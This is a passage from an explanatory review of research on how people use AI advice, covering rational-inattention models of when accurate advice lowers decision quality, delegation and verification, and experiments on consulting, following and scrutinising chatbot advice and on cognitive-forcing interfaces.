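Gross value averages the payoffs of a decision over what might be true, so it differs from the share of decisions that turn out right. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who correctly judges that a patient's skin condition is most likely melanoma when it is actually psoriasis. Scoring the diagnosis as wrong ignores how reasonable it was given the evidence, and that missing a melanoma does more harm than a needless test.

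### Why advice is safe when there are two possibilities

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, modeled a rationally inattentive person who gets accurate but incomplete information from a machine without cognitive effort. They proved that, with two possible states and two possible decisions, this information never lowers accuracy or net value.

Suppose a right decision about an invoice is worth 1 to the clerk and λ is 0.5. By their formulas, she investigates until she is about 88% sure, which is e^(1/λ)/(1 + e^(1/λ)), and decides at once if she starts out surer than that. Suppose also that she thinks an invoice has a 25% chance of needing a query, and the software's advice is equally likely to move this to 5% or 45%. At 5% she pays without investigating and is right 95% of the time. At 45% she investigates and is right 88% of the time. Her average rises from 88%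 to almost 92%, although she now investigates only half the invoices, because she skips investigating only when the advice has made her surer than her own investigation would have.

In the same model, advice can increase both effort and one type of error. If only 10% of invoices needed a query, the clerk would pay them all unread and be right 90% of the time. If software correctly cleared 80% of all invoices, half of the remaining 20% would need a query, and she would investigate that 20%. She would then wrongly hold 1.2% of all invoices, up from none, but wrongly pay only 1.2%, down from 10%.

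### The convexity criterion

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, worked out when this protection holds in general. Their model has four steps.

1. The person starts with a belief µ₀ about the possible states.
2. The AI's advice changes that belief. The new beliefs, weighted by how often each message occurs, average to µ₀.
3. The person decides how much more to find out, choosing whatever gives the highest net value.
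4. The person makes the decision, and the researchers judge it by its gross value.

Let *G*(µ) be the gross value that results when a person starts step 3 with belief µ. Advice can never lower expected gross value if *G* is convex, which means that for any two beliefs µ₁ and µ₂ and any share *t* between 0 and 1,

*G*(*t*µ₁ + (1 − *t*)µ₂) ≤ *t* *G*(µ₁) + (1 − *t*) *G*(µ₂).

The left side is the quality of decisions without advice, starting from the average belief. The right side is the average quality when advice first moves the person to one of the two beliefs. If the inequality fails for some pair, advice with two messages, one leading to each belief, makes decisions worse.

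With two possible states, *G* is always convex. Chen and colleagues proved this for any number of possible decisions, any payoffs, and any cost equal to the expected fall in a concave measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. This extends the 2024 result, which covered two decisions and an entropy cost. With two states, beliefs can only move along a line, towards one state or the other, but with a third state, advice can settle one question and make another no longer worth asking.

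### Accurate advice that leads to worse treatment

In their smallest example of harm, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is mildly good for low-risk patients, harmful for patients with a contraindication and very good for severe ones. Not treating has a payoff of 0, and each unit of entropy removed subtracts 1 from the payoff. The AI always correctly tells the doctor whether the patient is severe.

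| | Share of patients | Payoff of treating | Treated without AI | Treated with AI | Value without AI | Value with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.3 | +1 | 44% | 0% | +0.133 | 0 |
| Contraindicated | 0.6 | −3 | 1% | 0% | −0.026 | 0 |
| Severe | 0.1 | +3 | 86% | 100% | +0.257 | +0.300 |
| **Gross value** | | | | | **0.364** | **0.300** |
| Cost of testing | | | | | 0.244 | 0 |
| **Net value** | | | | | **0.120** | **0.300** |

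Without the AI, the doctor tests patients before deciding, and ends up treating most severe patients, almost half of the low-risk ones and almost no one whom treatment would harm. With the AI, the doctor treats the severe patients and stops testing the rest. A third of the rest are low-risk and two-thirds are contraindicated, so treating them all would be a bad mistake. A perfect test would have a benefit of only 0.33 per patient and a burden of 0.64, and the burden of any less thorough test would also outweigh its benefit.

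Testing was worthwhile before the advice because the same tests found both kinds of patient who benefit from treatment. Once the AI identified the kind that made testing more valuable, finding the other kind was not enough to justify testing. Gross value fell by 17.6%, although the AI was never wrong and the doctor made no reasoning errors.

Advice that replaces investigation does harm only where people would otherwise have investigated, so the size of the loss depends on the price of information. If information cost half as much, the doctor would still test after the advice, but less thoroughly, and gross value would fall only from 0.533 to 0.505, or about 5%. If it cost three times as much, a doctor without the AI would test nobody and treat nobody, so the same advice would raise gross value from 0 to 0.3.

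### Diluted attention and clearer advice

Advice can also redirect attention without stopping it. In a second example, a person sorts cases into three serious categories, each worth 30 when correct, and a routine one worth 5. Getting information takes so much attention that, without advice, she never uses the routine category, even though 62% of cases belong there. The AI then identifies a large group in which 70% of cases are routine. She files most of this group as routine and looks less hard for the serious cases among them. Net value rises from 4.19 to 4.35, while gross value falls from 4.594 to 4.567. The drop in gross value is only 0.6%, so the example shows that such a loss is possible but gives little cause for alarm.

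Chen and colleagues show that wherever harmful advice is possible, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers gross value and then raises it. In one case, gross value falls from 5.36 without advice to 4.42 with a coarse signal, then rises to 5.72 when the AI reveals everything. A developer who tested only the first few improvements might conclude that better predictions make users' decisions worse.

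Making advice easier to interpret can also lower gross value. People ignore advice and investigate for themselves when interpreting it takes more effort than finding out the same thing directly. Once interpretation becomes easy, they use the advice and may investigate less. In a numerical example, gross value is 3.71 when interpretation takes too much effort to be worthwhile and 3.47 when it takes none. Gross value is lowest, at 3.45, between these extremes, where people interpret the advice only partly but still cut back on their own investigation.

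This matters for proxy tasks because forward simulation rewards explanations that are easy to interpret. That doesn't mean designers should make explanations obscure. The highlighted routes in the maze experiments made the AI's answer easier to check, which is closer to making a person's own investigation easier. In this model, making that investigation easier can't lower gross value, because people gather at least as much information as before, and any extra improves their decisions enough to justify the effort. So two explanations that readers find equally clear could have opposite effects, depending on whether they make the conclusion easier to grasp or the facts easier to verify.

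### Two correct verdicts on the same aid

Chen and colleagues don't discuss preference ratings, but the treatment example gives a reason to distrust such ratings even when people give them after making real decisions. The argument from optional attention gave no such reason. If asked whether to keep the AI, the doctor should say yes, because it more than doubles net value. An auditor who looks only at which patients got treatment should report that decisions got worse, and both would be correct. People may accurately report that an aid is worth having, but its value may come from the effort it saves.

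Whether the aid is an improvement overall depends on who pays for the tests and who misses out on treatment. If the hospital pays for the tests and values a unit of testing as much as a unit of health, it should agree with the doctor. A patient who didn't pay for the tests and misses a useful treatment has reason to agree with the auditor.

An aid that offers less information can also be better for its user. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares software that reports probabilities with software whose output already accounts for how harmful each kind of error would be. If people can use probabilities without effort, reporting them is at least as good under his assumptions. If using them takes enough attention, the second kind of software can leave people better off, even though it discards information. The clerk might be right to prefer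 a screen that shows "hold" to one that shows a 37% chance of fraud.

None of this explains the preferences in the meals experiment very well, because the ingredient lists people preferred after making decisions were, if anything, more tiring to read than the examples.

### What yes-or-no tasks would miss

The meals task had two possible answers, and the AI's recommendations improved people's decisions, as the two-state result predicts. This supports the model only weakly, because the AI was right far more often than people working alone and would probably have helped them whatever their reasons for following it.

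More importantly, such tasks can't reproduce the harm in the treatment example if people behave as the model assumes. The mazes couldn't either, even with four exits. Chen and colleagues proved that, with entropy costs, advice never lowers gross value when every correct answer is worth the same, however many categories people sort cases into. Most laboratory tasks give equal credit for each right answer. They can show people copying bad advice, but they leave out one way good advice might lead to bad decisions.

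To test for it, an experiment would need at least three states with unequal stakes. Invoices could be correct, slightly overcharged or fraudulent, with a penalty for holding a correct one. The experiment would test whether people still look for overcharges when the software identifies every fraud. The experimenter would have to record both what people looked up after seeing the advice and what they decided. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations auditing AI systems also track follow-up tests, searches and record reviews.

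The two-state guarantee also applies only to the comparison between decisions with and without advice, not between two designs, and it assumes that absorbing the advice takes no effort. The two versions of the invoice software differed in how much effort they took to read, so the theorem does not rule out worse decisions from the version with better reasons.

### When people misjudge the AI

The model assumes that people know how reliable the AI is and revise their beliefs correctly. If they trust it too much, advice can do harm even when there are only two states. Suppose the clerk thinks an invoice is equally likely to be good or bad, and would investigate until she was 88% sure. Software that is right 75% of the time recommends paying it. If she knew the true figure, she would still investigate until she was 88% sure. If she thought the software was right 95% of the time, she would pay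 without investigating and be right only 75% of the time. Something like this may have happened in the experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, where people with access to an AI's mostly wrong advice did worse than people without it.

Too little trust seems less dangerous. In an extension of their model, Boyacı and colleagues let people only partly update towards the belief that the machine's information warrants, and accuracy still never falls. However, their proof calculates accuracy from the person's own beliefs, so for a distrustful person it shows how often she expects to be right, which may differ from how often she is. They also find that accuracy never falls when the machine makes errors, provided people know its error rates.

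The assumptions about how much effort it takes to acquire information are harder to test. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) describes researchers' assumptions about how people acquire information as hard to verify, and shows that in most settings the economic environment alone does not restrict what information people might end up with. Measuring effort with entropy also assumes that every pair of states is equally hard to tell apart, but a doctor may need a minute to rule out one condition and a biopsy to rule out another.

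Whether users are right to like an aid depends partly on how the effort of attention is measured. With entropy costs, free advice never lowers net value. Chen and colleagues give another example, with a different measure of uncertainty, in which advice lowers gross value by 22.5% and net value by 21.1%. In that example, the effort an investigation takes depends on what the doctor believes before starting it. Advice can change those beliefs in a way that makes investigating harder, and the doctor cannot unlearn it.

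### When work comes as a package

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and verify the result. If *d* is the probability that she delegates and φ the chance that she spots an AI error, then

chance of success = (1 − *d*)*p*_w + *d* *p*_a + *d*(1 − *p*_a)φ*p*_w,

where *p*_w and *p*_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI. The last term covers errors that she catches and then puts right by redoing the task. She chooses what is best for her, while her employer has more at stake in the outcome and bears only part of her effort.

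In their main illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to her and 26 more to her employer. Her effort also costs her employer 30% of what it costs her. If doing the task costs her 2 and she is too poor at verification for checking the AI's work to be worthwhile, delegating loses her 1.4 in expected value but saves her 2, so she gains 0.6. Her employer loses 2.6 and saves 0.6, ending up 2 worse off.

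A better AI can make this worse. Suppose a worker counts the effort of doing a task as a loss of 1.2. She would do it herself when the AI succeeds 65% of the time, because delegating would mean a loss of 1.4. If the AI improved to 70%, the loss from delegating would fall to 0.7, so she would hand the task over, and the success rate would fall from 75% to 70%. She switches completely as soon as delegating becomes the smaller loss. Huang and colleagues found that small improvements in a worker's ability to verify can also lead her to delegate before she can verify well enough to protect the result.

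Quality falls in these tasks even though they have only two outcomes and the worker knows exactly how good the AI is. The two-state guarantee doesn't apply because she can't do her own work in small increments. Under rational inattention, someone whom the AI has made 65% sure could gather information little by little until she was as sure as she would have been alone. The worker in these tasks must either verify the AI's result with whatever skill she has or do the whole task herself. The guarantee is therefore more relevant when people can check work a little at a time than when checking means starting again.

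Huang and colleagues also fitted their model to one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases, counting a case as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. Working alone, the clinician got 17 cases right and the AI got 14. With the AI's help, the clinician got 15 right and took about a third less time. By the model's formula, φ was only 9%, meaning that the clinician caught and corrected few of the AI's mistakes. The two-case difference in the clinician's results could easily be chance, and the researchers present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's parameters, not as a test of its causal claims.

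## Whether people consult the AI, examine its reasons and follow it

A person who is free to ignore an AI makes up to three choices: whether to consult it, whether to examine its advice, and whether to follow that advice by giving the AI's answer as her own. One choice does not determine the others, since she may follow advice without examining it or reject it after examining it.

In the meals and maze experiments, the AI's recommendation was always on screen for people who had its help, so they could skip the reasons or reject the advice but could not leave it unopened. Such a study measures only whether people examine the reasons and follow the advice, so it can lead designers to choose the wrong version for software that shows its advice only when the user clicks a button. Suppose the clerk gets 16 of 24 invoices right alone, 20 when she sees one version's advice on every invoice, and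 21 when she sees a slower version's. The slower version scores higher in a study that always displays the advice. But if she opens the faster version's advice on 80% of invoices and the slower version's on 40%, she gets 16 + 0.8 × 4 = 19.2 right with the faster version and 16 + 0.4 × 5 = 18 with the slower one.

### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, recorded whether people used a chatbot they were free to ignore. Their three preregistered experiments involved 1,372 people, counting those in a small online repeat of the first. Everyone answered seven trick questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test and typed their own answers. A version of ChatGPT was available beside the question, and people could use it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the intuitive wrong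 one, at random, with a short justification.

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 54.4% | 52.8% | – |
| Followed its advice after consulting it | 92.7% | 79.8% | – |
| Answered correctly | 71.0% | 31.5% | 45.8% |

People rejected the chatbot's wrong advice more often than its right advice, so they noticed some of the mistakes, but they still followed four-fifths of the wrong advice they saw. Having the chatbot also raised their average confidence in their own answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

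The 79.8% is a share of the wrong advice that people opened. That is about 42% of all the questions on which the chatbot was wrong. Overreliance in the wider sense, which counts any answer that matches the chatbot's wrong one, is higher, because some people who never opened the chatbot will have given the same answer on their own.

### Rebuilding the scores

The consultation and following rates roughly account for the accuracy figures. Suppose that people who left the chatbot closed did as well as people who had no chatbot, and that everyone who rejected wrong advice found the right answer. Then the expected scores are

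chatbot right: 0.544 × 0.927 + 0.456 × 0.458 = 71.3%

chatbot wrong: 0.528 × 0.202 + 0.472 × 0.458 = 32.3%

The actual scores were 71.0% and 31.5%. The second estimate is slightly too high because, across the three experiments, about a quarter of the people who rejected wrong advice gave another wrong answer. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to 29.5%.

A good fit does not prove the assumptions right, because people chose when to consult the chatbot. Those with a higher need for cognition opened it less often, and they may be better than average at trick questions, which would raise the accuracy of unaided answers above 45.8%. But trick questions also make people confident in wrong answers, and confident people have little reason to ask for help, which would lower that accuracy. The two effects could cancel out and produce a good fit by chance.

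Self-selection also complicates comparisons between frequent and infrequent users. Shaw and Nave plot accuracy against how often each person used the chatbot, and describe the result as a dose–response relationship. Frequent users' accuracy with right advice can fairly be compared with their accuracy with wrong advice, because the advice was assigned at random. But people chose how often to use the chatbot, so the plot cannot show that infrequent users would perform like frequent users if they consulted it more.

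Random assignment allows a safer estimate of the effect of opening the chatbot. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions. If an unopened chatbot has no effect, the whole loss came from the 52.8% of questions on which people opened it, so accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 points on average. By the same reasoning, opening correct advice raised accuracy by about 46 points. These estimates don't depend on who chose to consult the chatbot, but they would be wrong if people tried less hard on the questions they answered alone because they knew help was available.

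Many of the 79.8% who "followed" wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people tend to give anyway, and people without the chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong. Still, if about 46% of the people who opened wrong advice would otherwise have been right, the 27-point loss means that the chatbot misled more than half of that 46%.

### Hurry, money and feedback

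The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. They consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% for people without a time limit, so the time limit did not lead them to ask for more help. Participants followed advice less often than in the first experiment, where the rate was above 90%. Even without a time limit, people followed 80.3% of the right advice they opened and 74.6% of the wrong advice.

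In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they opened, compared with 20.0% among participants who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

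However, they also did much better on a question that everyone answered without the chatbot.

| | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 12 points in one group and 19 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Money and feedback improved people's answers generally, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from wrong advice. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Feedback can show people that the chatbot is often wrong and so give them a reason to check its answers, even if the money makes no difference.

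### Whether following the AI is surrender

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work but keeps thinking about it. When people had opened wrong advice, they followed it in 73.2% of cases, which the researchers classed as surrender. In 19.7% of cases, people rejected the advice and answered correctly, which the researchers classed as offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the advice but still gave a wrong answer.

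The classification uses people's answers to infer whether they scrutinized the chatbot's advice. Someone who works through the chatbot's justification and finds it convincing counts as having surrendered, as does someone who had settled on the same wrong answer before opening the chatbot. Someone who rejects the advice out of general distrust and happens to be right counts as having offloaded. The experiments show that wrong advice changed many answers, but they are much weaker evidence of how carefully people examined it.

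Following the AI can also be sensible. Shaw and Nave concede that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal. The chatbot in their first experiment was wrong about half the time, yet someone who copied its every answer would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the 45.8% that people averaged alone. People who expected it to be as reliable as an ordinary chatbot had a stronger reason to follow it, and that expectation could also explain their higher confidence. By Holstein and colleagues' rule, saving effort is another reason to follow it.

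This defence is weaker for people who could have solved the problem themselves. Someone who can spot a mistake with a minute's thought does better by checking the chatbot's answer than by copying or ignoring it. In the first experiment, though, people earned nothing extra for a right answer, so they may not have thought checking was worth the time.

### Asking instead of saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues used an AI that was almost always wrong to try to rule out the explanation that people follow AI advice because it is sensible to do so. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that a language model would probably invent. People could always decline to answer.

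In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments with no money at stake, people without AI advice answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it. Some people must therefore have abandoned answers that they knew or could have guessed. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

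People consulted this AI on about nine questions in ten when no money was at stake, compared with about half in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. This is probably because Shaw and Nave used trick questions, which look solvable, while the questions here were about facts that people couldn't work out, such as the colour of a turtle in a film they hadn't seen.

The last experiment showed the advice to everyone who had the AI, so whether people followed it can be studied separately from whether they consulted it. Without money at stake, people who saw the advice automatically declined 1% of questions, about the same as when they had to request it. Gains and losses of 10 cents per answer raised accuracy from 7% to 14%. In the otherwise similar experiment with optional advice, the same payments raised accuracy from 11% to 16% and reduced requests from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. People who saw the advice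 automatically could not request less of it, so the payments must have made them follow it less. The drop in requests therefore probably explains only part of the improvement in accuracy when the advice was optional.

People would have lost less money by declining more questions. With the payments and optional advice, they answered 16% of the questions correctly and declined 8%, so they must have been wrong on about 76% and lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without the AI lost about half a cent per question.

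The researchers deliberately picked questions on which the AI was unreliable, so these losses don't show that people were unreasonable to follow its advice. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same questions on three more advanced models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone who expected a good answer was wrong about this AI on these questions, but not necessarily about AI in general. In a stricter test, people would learn the AI's error rate before choosing.

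### Who asks for advice

A consultation rate of 50% could mean that everyone asks half the time, or that half of the people always ask and the rest never do. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, found a pattern closer to the latter. They had 69 people, as part of a university course, forecast figures such as the number of applications to a city's grant programme. One AI's recommendation was always on the screen. To see another's, people had to type a code before a timer ran out. (Some designers put an AI's main advice behind a button for a different reason, to make people think before they see it.)

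With four-character codes, people obtained the extra advice 50.7% of the time. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it in each of the two rounds, about 34 of the 69 people would have obtained it exactly once. Only 12 did, while 29 obtained it both times and 28 never did. Over ten rounds with codes of various lengths, 20 people never obtained the extra advice and three obtained it every time. Similarly, 170 of the 485 participants in Shaw and Nave's second experiment opened the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy did not detectably depend on whether the chatbot was right. Better advice would do little for people like these unless something also persuaded them to open it.

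Longer codes reduced consultation, though partly because people mistyped them or ran out of time.

| Length of code | Tried to get the advice | Obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 53.6% | 50.7% |
| 10 characters | 42.4% | 24.6% |

The share of rounds in which people obtained the advice fell by 26 percentage points, but the share in which they tried to obtain it fell by only 11. Counting only successful openings would therefore overstate how much interest people lost. Even the smaller fall may not be due to the effort of typing, because everyone was given the codes in the same order, from short to long, and the forecasting tasks changed as well. People may have become bored, or found the later tasks easier.

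People can also consult someone else about the AI's advice. In Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), *Does More Advice Help?*, 336 crowd workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The AI's recommendation was always visible, and some participants could click a button to see another worker's judgement. In the group whose second opinions came from workers who agreed with the AI fairly often, 34.0% of participants asked for at least one, compared with 38.8% in the group whose second opinions disagreed with the AI more often. The reported rates imply that people in both groups requested a second opinion on only about 15% of reviews. The reviews were almost 300 words long, but people spent an average of only five to eight seconds on each decision, so they can't have read most of the reviews in full.

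People who used the button asked for a second opinion only slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, and the overall difference may be due to chance. In the group with more agreeable second opinions, they asked on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. In the other group, the figures were 43% and 37%.

Across all participants, the button increased underreliance without significantly reducing overreliance. The results looked better among the 31 people who asked for an agreeable second opinion at least once. Their overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people who had no button, and their underreliance was not significantly higher. Users in the other group had lower overreliance but higher underreliance.

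Lu and colleagues treat the favourable result as exploratory, and self-selection could explain it. They matched people on characteristics such as age, education and scores on a short reasoning test. But they couldn't match people on their initial doubts about the AI, and people who doubt it are probably more likely both to ask for a second opinion and to reject its advice.

### When the AI withholds its advice

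Some AI systems can withhold advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. It analysed the choices of 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, each time choosing an option before seeing the AI's response and then deciding whether to change it. One group always got a recommendation. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but the AI displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups then got advice under the same rules on the last two decisions.

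| Accepted the advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice made confident people more willing to follow it later. Less confident people became slightly less willing, which could be chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because confident people find it mentally tiring to keep reconciling their own judgement with the AI's. If so, the number of cases on which a study shows advice can affect how much of it people follow.

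However, on the two decisions where the AI stayed silent for one group, it recommended an alternative to the other group, even if the person had already chosen a good option. Confident people may have grown tired of these needless suggestions, which would lower their acceptance even if silence had no benefit of its own.

Acceptance is also a poor measure of decision quality here. Each decision had two good options, and if someone had already picked one, the AI recommended the other, so accepting its advice made the decision no better. An exploratory analysis suggests that withholding advice made confident people's decisions more accurate, which is more relevant than acceptance to whether designers should withhold it.

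### When people examine the reasons

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare different kinds of explanation for an AI's advice, but found that participants often barely looked at them. The 283 people in their analysis predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

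The researchers hid an instruction to choose the incorrect answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who took this test missed it. The test exaggerates the problem because it used the easiest case, in which everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. But people were also quick elsewhere, spending less than five seconds on the final choice in 44.8% of all cases.

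They spent only about half as long on it when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it misses the mistakes that the person and the AI share. Judging by the reported figures, both were wrong in roughly one case in ten. In fewer than 1% of cases, people abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed, so they can have corrected very few of these mistakes.

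When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it. They could have done as well by copying the AI, which was right 73% of the time.

The explanations came as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text, all with the same kind of information. People took about four times as long to make their final choice with the text as with no explanation, and about twice as long with highlights. The text and the bar chart also persuaded more people to switch. But among people without experience of AI, the text was almost as persuasive when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). People with experience were more selective (37% when it was wrong and 51% when it was right). These comparisons come from small subgroups in an exploratory analysis, but they give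 no reason to assume that explanations that hold people's attention longer will help them catch more mistakes.

Some people are also more inclined than others to open explanations. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) studied tutoring software that teaches an algorithm for solving problems with several constraints. When a student's behaviour suggests that they are learning little, the software gives a hint, such as to reset the problem less often. The researchers added explanations of why the student had received the hint. Students with access to these explanations trusted the hints more, found them more useful and were more willing to use them again. How much students looked at the explanations and how much they learned depended on personal characteristics. Need for cognition, conscientiousness and an ability related to reading were among the characteristics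 that affected one or the other.

Conati and colleagues also describe two studies of a music recommender. In one, people saw explanations only if they opened them, and their need for cognition influenced how the explanations affected their confidence in the playlists they made. In the other, the explanations were always visible, and the researchers did not find this effect. The studies may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest that showing explanations to everyone can hide differences between people that matter when opening them is optional.

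### Clicks, reading time and eye movements

Researchers can't observe scrutiny directly, so they rely on signs of attention that each miss something.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Whether someone opened the advice or the reasons | Whether she read them, or tried to open them and failed |
| Time | How long she took to answer | Whether she was thinking, reading a long text or distracted |
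| Hidden instructions | Whether she noticed a particular sentence | Skimming that was enough for the decision |
| Eye tracking | Where she looked, and for how long | What she made of it |

Decision time is particularly hard to interpret, although it is easy to record. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people were right in 75% of cases when they made their final choice within two seconds, and in 67% when they took more than twenty. The extra thought probably did no harm, since people take longer over difficult cases and would have made more mistakes on them anyway.

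Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested software that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift has too many staff. Twelve ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud as they accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without. The explanations were a few words long, for example "reduction of overstaffing".

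| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time on the advice and any explanations (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of looking time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions, out of seven (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

In a study with 16 participants, explanations led people to look more at the advice and less at the shift plan, but barely changed how many suggestions they accepted. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect on acceptance. It also didn't measure whether people accepted the right suggestions. Thinking aloud and wearing eye-tracking glasses may have made participants more careful than they would be on a busy ward.

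Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that gaze changed because the explanations reduced the need to verify the advice by eye. The change may also be partly due to the extra text beside the advice. In both versions, people spent an average of about 162 seconds in total looking at the advice, the list of rule violations and the plan, so any extra time on the advice came largely out of time spent on the plan. Managers have to look at the plan to check whether a shift really has too many staff, so the explanations may have increased attention to the AI while reducing scrutiny of its advice.

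## What happens when an interface makes people think first

According to the argument from optional attention, proxy tasks and real decisions give different results because only a proxy task requires people to attend to the AI. If so, requiring attention during a real decision should change the results. Researchers can test this with cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance of advice. It comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

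If making people think first helps them catch more of the AI's mistakes, that would show that optional attention lets mistakes through. Evidence that proxy tasks pick the wrong design would require a different result, in which thinking first changes which of two designs works better. Most experiments have tested only whether people catch more mistakes.

### Three ways to hold back advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known test, showed people photographs of meals. For each meal, people chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Guessing would find the right ingredient 10% of the time and the best complete answer 1% of the time. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. In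 a quarter of cases it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one.

| Type | Design | When the AI's advice and reasons appeared |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | Never |
| Simple explanations | Explanation | At once |
| Simple explanations | Uncertainty | At once, with the AI's confidence if it was unsure |
| Forcing | On demand | When the person clicked a button |
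| Forcing | Answer first | After the person had given an answer, which they could then change |
| Forcing | Wait | After 30 seconds |

The researchers analysed data from 199 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each person judged two sets of 12 meals, with a different design for each set. Results did not differ significantly between the two simple designs or among the three forcing designs, so the main results combine the designs within each group.

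The researchers had also removed 49 people who chose ingredients that were not on the plate for more than 55% of the questions. This is a reasonable check on data quality, but it excludes some of the people who pay the least attention when attention is optional.

### More mistakes caught, some good advice lost

| Found the ingredient with the most carbohydrate | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing |
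|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices and reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. With or without forcing, people chose some other wrong ingredient about a quarter of the time. But people without the AI still did much better on these meals, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from wrong advice.

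Over all meals, forcing made almost no difference, so it must have cost something when the AI was right. The last row of the table estimates this cost from the other two, given that a quarter of the advice was wrong. For forcing, the calculation is

(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67.

The same calculation gives 0.72 for simple explanations, so the loss was about 5 percentage points. Rounding in the published figures alone means it could be anywhere from 3 to 7 points, and given the standard errors, the true loss could be zero or twice the estimate.

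If these figures held at other error rates, forcing would raise total accuracy only when the AI was wrong in more than about 21% of cases. With an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, forcing would lower total accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. In the experiment, someone who always copied the AI's choice of ingredient would have scored 75%, far above the average with any type of design.

Forcing seems to have made people more selective about the AI's advice as well as less reliant on it. If it had only made them ignore the AI more often, and they did as well on those meals as people who never had the AI, they would have had to ignore it on 46% of meals to raise their accuracy from 8% to 27% when the advice was wrong. Their accuracy when the advice was right would then have fallen to about 57%, and their overall accuracy to about 50%. Their actual overall accuracy was 57%. This is a rough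 check, because people might ignore the AI mainly on meals they find easy.

### What forcing compels people to do

The three designs gave people time or cause to think about the meal before seeing the advice, but none required them to examine the AI's reasons. Forward simulation, by contrast, directs attention to the AI itself. The on-demand design made attention to the AI even more optional, since people could leave the advice unopened. The researchers counted it as a light form of forcing because they expected people who had asked for advice to engage with it.

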